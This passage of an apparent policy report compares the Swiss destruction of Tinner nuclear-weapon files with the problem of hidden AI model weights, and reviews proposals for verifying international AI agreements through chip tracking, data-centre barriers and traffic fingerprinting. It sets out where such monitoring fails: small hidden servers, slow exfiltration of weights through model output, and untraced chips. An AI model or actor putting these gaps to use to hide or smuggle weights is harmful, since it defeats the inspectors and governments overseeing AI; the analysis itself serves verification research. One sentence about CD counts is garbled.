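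Swiss police searched the family's homes in November 2004. The computer files they seized were encrypted and hard to decipher, according to Albright. IAEA experts, whom the prosecutors had asked for help, did not find plans for nuclear weapons among the material until the spring of 2006. Witnesses told the delegation that the plans came to 30 or 40 digital files, or 200 to 220 pages.

Albright describes these designs as smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya, and small enough for the missiles of Iran and North Korea, two of Khan's other customers. American officials told the Swiss that Khan had ordered that plans from Pakistan's weapons programme be digitized, and that the Tinners had brought copies into Switzerland. Khan denied supplying the plans, according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*.

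Albright reports that the police seized more than 1,000 megabytes of data, while HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says*, a news story about a draft of his report, gives more than 1,000 gigabytes. One of them probably has the wrong unit. Either way, the weapon plans were a small part of the total. At a megabyte per scanned page, 220 pages take up 220 MB. In October 2006 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that a single CD-ROM could hold plans for both centrifuges and weapons. A CD holds about 700 MB, so Kimi K3 would fill more than 2,200 of them.

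Copies accumulated quickly, and officials made many of them. The table lists the copies mentioned in the two parliamentary reports on the case. Some of these may not have included the weapon plans.

| Date | Who obtained or made copies |
| --- | --- |
| June 2003 | Six American intelligence agents copied all the electronic data at the Tinners' home |
| November 2004 | Swiss police seized data but left the originals in the house |
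| Mid-2006 | Police prepared three sets of their final report with copied evidence: one for the investigating judge, one for the prosecutors and one for themselves |
| October 2006 | Police returned for the originals and found many more copies of documents they already had |
| November 2006 | The IAEA received copies of the papers it had asked for |
| During the case | Two federal courts received copies of documents in the file |

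The suspects kept the originals of the weapon plans for almost two years after the first search, and for several months after experts had identified the plans (second row).

Albright writes that the Tinners worked for the CIA but apparently did not mention the weapon designs. If the American agents did copy everything in 2003, the United States may have had the designs for years without knowing it.

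### What the IAEA could find out about other copies

The IAEA's experts could tell weapon designs from ordinary engineering drawings and judge how dangerous they were, but they could not determine who else had the designs. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the digital files, and called this "a very scary possibility". He did not see how the authorities could recover designs without knowing who held them.

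He inferred this from the way the network did business, since Khan had already sold one design to Libya. The inference does not show that any particular customer had the newer designs. The Tinners refused to tell the Swiss authorities where the designs were. The acting Swiss attorney general had warned in August 2006 that the family might have hidden copies in Switzerland or abroad.

The network's paperwork was the best remaining lead. Invoices and shipping papers could identify companies and people whom investigators did not yet know, some of whom might have received the designs. In December 2007 three IAEA experts spent two days with the seized documents and found new information about Khan's business relationships, but nothing remarkable about the technology. By then the Swiss government had ordered the destruction of the whole collection.

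### The order to destroy everything

The government made its decision on 14 November 2007 and kept it secret until President Pascal Couchepin announced it the following May. He said the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Switzerland had given up nuclear weapons, did not allow the country to keep the plans, and that terrorists or another state might obtain them (Swissinfo).

This explains why the government destroyed the 200 or so pages of weapon plans, but the order covered everything that police had seized from the Tinners. The justice ministry had given the government several reasons for going that far:

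- Sorting the documents would take a lot of work and might miss some of the weapon plans.
- The extra experts needed for sorting would also see the plans.
- Switzerland could not be certain of meeting its treaty obligations if anything remained.
- The United States argued that the enrichment documents were dangerous too.

The last of these was doubtful. The Americans argued that enrichment could help someone build a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Swiss government experts told the delegation that enrichment would not make such a bomb more effective.

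The IAEA asked the Swiss government to destroy the most sensitive papers first and let IAEA experts study the rest. The government partly agreed. The experts chose about 20 binders to examine further, and officials destroyed everything else between 25 and 27 February 2008 and those binders on 6 June. The order to destroy the papers dates from 2007, which several news reports wrongly give as the year of the destruction.

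### Thirty-nine binders in the archive

On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the Tinner case came across 39 binders in his own office's archive. They held the prosecutors' copy of the 2006 police report, including weapon designs. The *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) of the Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales, the parliamentary oversight committees, describes the episode.

Nobody seems to have hidden the binders. The police had offered the prosecutors a spare set, and an administrator had accepted it without telling the prosecutor in charge. The office had no room for the binders, so they went to the archive and people forgot about them. When the government ordered every copy destroyed, a team led by a senior justice official spent about six weeks collecting the documents from different departments, but it missed these binders and the copies in the courts.

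The 39 binders, each about 7 cm thick, take up nearly three metres of shelf. They were in a locked room in the same building as the prosecutors, and the searchers wanted to find them. The delegation concluded that careful questions about who had made, sent and stored copies would have led the team to the binders. A search for copies of a model would depend on similar records and on honest answers.

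An IAEA expert found 103 pages of weapon designs in the binders, or 58 without duplicates. At ten seconds a page, someone could have photographed those 58 in under ten minutes.

The rediscovery led to a second dispute. In June 2009 the government decided to destroy the 103 pages before the criminal case ended and replace them with sheets describing what had been there. It refused the investigating judge's demand for the documents, so he searched the federal police offices with the help of the Bern cantonal police. He took a safe that he thought held the keys, but he did not get the papers. The government later postponed the destruction. Officials destroyed the copies after a court convicted the Tinners, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

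### Was the destruction justified?

Critics objected first to the loss of evidence. The investigating judge never saw most of the originals, and a defence lawyer could claim that the missing papers would have proved the Tinners innocent. The government admitted interfering in a criminal case, but argued that the danger to international security outweighed this. In its formal reply to the delegation, it maintained that it had acted within the law (EJPD's *Fall Tinner* (2009)).

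The legal argument was weaker than Couchepin had made it sound. In June 2009 the IAEA told the Swiss that a country without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess such designs, but that the purpose mattered. A country holding them for a prosecution had to limit access strictly and end it once they had served that purpose. The government also would not let the judge add the enrichment documents to the case file, although no treaty prohibited Switzerland from holding them and private citizens could legally own similar papers.

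The delegation also rejected the claim that the designs could not be kept safely. It thought a sovereign state should be able to guard fewer than a hundred pages, and pointed out that 16 months had passed without any serious security alert between when the justice minister learned of the plans and when the government discussed the risk. The IAEA had refused to take the designs. The United States had offered to store them and give Swiss prosecutors access, but the Swiss government never seriously considered the offer. The government later said that handing the designs to a nuclear power would have compromised Swiss sovereignty.

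Some critics suspected another motive. Hirter, who covered the case for a Swiss political yearbook, reported claims that the CIA had wanted the files destroyed to protect its informants. The delegation confirmed that the United States had pressed for the sensitive documents to be removed or destroyed, but withheld the details of the minister's talks with American officials. The American pressure makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

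Another objection was that the destruction might not achieve its purpose. Dick Marty, a Swiss senator and former prosecutor, thought it unlikely that only one version of the documents existed, since private individuals had handled them (Swissinfo). The government could answer that destroying the Swiss copies still removed one place from which the designs might leak, and the IAEA agreed that destruction was the surest way to prevent access to those particular papers.

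Destroying the files eliminated the danger only if no other copies existed. If Khan's customers already had the designs, it achieved little, and it also removed business records that might have helped to find them. The government couldn't know which was true, but destroying the weapon plans after the trial and keeping the business records would have been reasonable in either case.

### How a warhead design differs from a working model

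To turn a warhead design into a weapon, someone needs fissile material, roughly 25 kg of uranium-235 by the IAEA's measure, and a workshop to shape it. Governments can therefore limit the damage from a leaked design by controlling the material. Leaked model weights, by contrast, can be used as soon as someone loads them onto suitable computers.

Weights need expensive equipment too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but that equipment costs far less. Swiss government experts estimated the cost of an enrichment plant at several hundred million francs. Two of the eight-H200 servers described earlier have enough memory for Kimi K3. They cost a few hundred thousand dollars each and can also be rented by the hour.

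The equipment for running a model also has many other uses. A country caught with undeclared highly enriched uranium would be suspected of seeking a weapon even if nobody found a warhead design. A room full of AI servers is weaker evidence of a forbidden model, because a company can use the same servers to run a customer-service program or a weather forecast, and can switch between them and the forbidden model in minutes.

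Using a design also requires skilled engineers, who have to understand the drawings, make the parts precisely and solve problems that the documents do not cover. The IAEA's expert said the Swiss papers lacked some of the information needed to build a weapon. LLaMA's first users also had to work out better settings, but volunteers did that within days and published the results.

In other respects, weights are easier to control than warhead designs. A small fragment of a weight file is practically useless, whereas a single drawing from a warhead design may solve a problem that has held up a weapons programme for years. Engineers who have studied a design will remember its main ideas after the papers are gone, but nobody can memorize a trillion parameters. A government that deleted every copy of a model would have to train it again to get it back, although it might still have the data and the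 method.

Warhead designs also keep their value longer than AI models. The Chinese design was 37 years old when Libya gave up its programme, and the physics had not changed. An AI model can fall behind within a year or two, as the leaked Mistral model did, so a hidden copy soon gives its owner little advantage over people using newer models. But the copy keeps its original abilities. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon today, a stored copy will still be able to do so in 37 years, on hardware that will probably be much cheaper.

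## Proposals for verifying AI agreements when weights are easy to hide

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would have inspectors track AI chips and the data centres that house them, because chips are much harder to hide than model weights. Inspectors in Iraq took a similar approach when they uncovered a weapons programme by following its purchases of growth medium.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and his co-authors, explains this choice. It compares the resources AI developers need by how much space each takes up and how many other uses it has. Training data and algorithms take up very little space. Large amounts of electricity are hard to hide, but everyone uses electricity. High-end AI chips take up a lot of space and have few other uses, so inspectors can count them without prying into much else.

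The same month, Harack, Trager and colleagues gave another reason in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that the number of chips is finite. The more chips inspectors can account for, the less computing anyone can do in secret. Similarly, the amount of plutonium missing from an inventory limits how much could have been stolen, but inspectors can't account for copies of a file this way.

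### What inspectors would monitor

The plan by Baker and his co-authors covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Governments would declare their large data centres, and the data centres would declare what they ran. Inspectors would then check four things:

- The declared work happened as described.
- It complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
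- There are no undeclared data centres.

The paper describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance with AI agreements. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. According to the paper, governments could "eventually" verify compliance, but a cheater could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

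Harack and colleagues similarly judge that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Under one of their schemes, devices in each data centre would record its work in a form the owner could not alter later. A jointly run data centre in neutral territory would then check the records without showing either side the other's secrets.

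In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites. Chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

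That helps with new chips, but inspectors would also have to find the ones already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. By a rough estimate, even a fairly good count like that could miss enough chips to run about 60,000 copies of Kimi K3, at 16 chips per copy.

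### Keeping copies inside the data centre

None of these plans relies on finding weight files. Harack and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to show that nobody has copied a set of data. They add that anyone can modify an open model or run it on a small scale for a few thousand dollars, so such use is much harder to govern than training.

Baker and his co-authors mostly leave small-scale AI use out of their plan, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer owners. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have about as much computing power as 33 NVIDIA H100 chips, so inspectors who wanted to control a few dozen AI chips would also have to track gaming computers. But they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when few people use it.

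The studies propose preventing copies of the weights from leaving the data centre. Scher and Thiergart argue that to monitor how people use a model, inspectors must know about every running copy. One approach they consider promising is to lock the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. Harack and colleagues describe several kinds of barrier. The simplest is to disconnect the data centre from all networks. Another is to use two keys, one held by each government, to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither can read a copy without the other's consent.

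A barrier still has to let the model's answers out, and a cheater could hide pieces of the weights in them, but the size of the file makes this slow. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connection of each group of, for example, 128 chips to roughly what text requires, so that the group cannot join a secret training run. If the group serves 4,000 people at once, each receiving 20 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token, it needs to send only 320 kilobytes per second. At that rate, sending out K3's weights would take eight weeks, even if the cheater used the entire connection. It would take about 15 years if the weights were hidden in 1% of the text.

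*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for checking a cluster's traffic afterwards. It would split the light in the optical cables and calculate hashes of everything that enters or leaves the cluster. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash, and a secure facility would check the data without revealing them. The device would also remove signals that hashes cannot catch, such as messages in the timing of the data. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

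That would protect the cables, but someone could still carry a drive out. Baker and his co-authors also mention encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them, which would make a stolen file useless without such a chip. Current chips are probably not secure enough for this. The paper cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's products. If the AI chips had similar flaws, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

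All these barriers could work for a model trained after an agreement takes effect, but a government could have copied its existing models before signing.

### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Whether tracking chips is a good substitute for tracking files depends on how many chips a hidden copy needs. The *Kimi K3* model card on Dell's version of the Hugging Face site lists Dell's XE9780 server, which holds eight NVIDIA B300 chips, as a suitable machine.

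A B300 has 288 GB of fast memory, so the 1.56 TB file fits on six. Eight provide about 2.3 TB, which leaves 0.7 TB for the data cached for each conversation in progress. A server of this class weighs about 140 kg and draws about 14 kW, as much as two home car chargers.

The speed for a single user depends mainly on how much the server has to read from memory for each token. The card gives K3 104 billion active parameters. The dimensions in the earlier count divide them as follows:

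48.6 billion in the experts × 4.25 bits = 26 GB

55.4 billion elsewhere × 16 bits = 111 GB

Generating each token requires reading 137 GB in total. Eight B300s together can read 64 TB per second, which allows at most about 470 tokens per second. Real speeds are often several times lower, but still much higher than human reading speed.

One server is enough to run K3 at normal speed. The server weighs about 1,400 times as much as a portable drive that can hold the file, and almost half a million times as much as a 2 TB memory card. It also needs a strong power supply, gives off as much heat as several electric heaters and has very loud fans. It is too big to hide in a pocket, but it would fit in a cellar or the back of a van.

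### Running the model slowly

A user who accepts slow output needs much less hardware. The 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro already fits on one desktop computer, though how much quality it loses is uncertain. K3 can run without further quantization on a standard server with two processors and no AI chips. Such a server can hold 3 TB of memory and read about 1.2 TB per second, enough for at most nine tokens per second.

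Even a desktop computer with 192 GB of memory could run the model, in principle. The 111 GB of weights used for every token would stay in memory, and the computer would fetch each token's 26 GB of experts from a fast solid-state drive. With typical parts, this takes about three seconds per token, or just over half an hour for a page of text.

According to the model card, K3 always reasons before it answers, so a hard question can take many tokens. The table shows how long each machine would need to generate 20,000 tokens. The times are the fastest that memory speed allows, and the figures for each machine's weight and power are typical of its kind.

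| Hardware | Weight | Power | Tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One server with eight B300s | 140 kg | 14 kW | 470 | 43 seconds |
| Two servers with eight H200s each | 260 kg | 20 kW | 280 | 71 seconds |
| Standard server without AI chips | 35 kg | 1 kW | 9 | 38 minutes |
| Desktop with a fast drive | 12 kg | 0.3 kW | 0.3 | 17 hours |
| Portable drive, for storage only | 0.1 kg | none | – | – |

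The bottom half of the table is a problem for any plan based on AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and inspectors could hardly register every standard server. Slow machines are of little use for running a cyberattack with hundreds of copies of a model, but someone who wants advice on making a pathogen may need only a few dozen answers and can wait overnight for each.

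Server memory also keeps growing. A server with eight H100s, NVIDIA's best chip in 2022, had 640 GB of memory, so holding K3 would have taken three servers. Three years later, one B300 server was enough.

### When a hidden copy becomes visible

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a data centre has to be before outsiders can find it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power, and assume about 1 kW of power for each.

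At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, most sites can be detected in satellite images by their cooling equipment. The computers need only about 2,000 square metres, but the site has large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks much like that of other buildings. At 100 kW, everything fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

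Electricity records also make small data centres hard to identify. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW, and millions of shops, offices and factories use about as much power as a 100 kW data centre.

DeepSeek has published figures that help convert these sizes into numbers of users. Over one day in early 2025, it ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A server generating answers produced about 14,800 tokens per second, enough for about 700 users at the usual speed of about 21 tokens per second each. K3 has almost three times as many active parameters, so 250 users per server is a cautious guess. B300s are faster, so a server using them could probably serve more.

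| Power | Servers running K3 | Users at once | Can outsiders find it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 kW | 1 | 250 | Almost certainly not |
| 100 kW | 7 | 1,750 | Very unlikely |
| 1 MW | 70 | 17,500 | Difficult |
| 10 MW | 700 | 175,000 | Usually, unless the owner hides it |

On these figures, a hidden copy becomes visible from outside only when it serves about 100,000 users or automated tasks at once. DeepSeek's 227 servers drew roughly 2 MW, so one of the most popular AI services in the world ran on less power than satellites can reliably detect. A public service of that size couldn't be secret because its customers would know about it, but a government could use the same servers for propaganda or hacking without telling anyone outside the project.

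The 10 MW figure could be too high or too low. Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten also think a determined government might be able to hide even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though with difficulty. Data centers could be hidden underwater, although a single server could easily be hidden elsewhere. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines how well heat, sound and images would reveal underwater sites.

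A strict agreement could set its limit far below what satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals. The strictest, a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and others, would monitor any group of more than about 16 H100s. The server for K3, with eight B300s, has the computing power of about 18 H100s, so this limit would just cover it. But 16 H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, enough for the 2.5-bit version of the model. The next strictest limit, equivalent to about 100 H100s, would cover neither setup. A low limit also doesn't help inspectors find undeclared machines. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants, and a project with one server may involve only two or three people who could report it.

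Tracking chips therefore works much better against large-scale violations than small ones. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, and so does running an existing one on a very large scale. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing either, but almost no chance of noticing a few people using a stolen model in private.

Baker and his co-authors accept that no limit will hold forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest focusing verification on the newest and most capable models, to give governments time to prepare defences before those models' abilities spread. For biological weapons, that might mean better vaccines and stricter checks on DNA orders. These measures would help even if nobody found the hidden copies.

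### The American export rule on weights

The United States once tried to control the weights themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added the weights of advanced AI models to the list of controlled exports, under a new entry numbered 4E091.

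The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Companies needed a licence to send these weights abroad, though many transfers involving firms from the United States and 18 close partners were exempt. The entry did not cover open-weight models, since anyone could already download them.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that gives:

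6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is about a tenth of the threshold, although the file is 893 GB. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 170 trillion tokens, but would take up only 50 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

Training computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but a threshold in bytes would have been worse, because a company could have halved the size of its file by rounding the weights. Rounding does not change how much computation was used in training. However, a customs officer who finds a weight file cannot tell from it how much computation the training took, so the rule depended on companies to know whether their weights were covered and apply for a licence.

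The Commerce Department argued that the most advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. It wanted to keep the weights from hostile governments while letting trusted partners use them. NVIDIA and other companies objected that the framework would slow innovation and drive foreign customers to other suppliers.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The complaint about second-tier treatment was mainly about the limits on how many chips those countries could buy. Rescinding the framework also meant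 dropping the control on weights, and the department gave no separate reason for that in the announcement.

The department promised a replacement, but its next steps again concerned chips. On the day of the announcement, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. In January 2026, when it began considering sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, it had still not issued a new control on weights.
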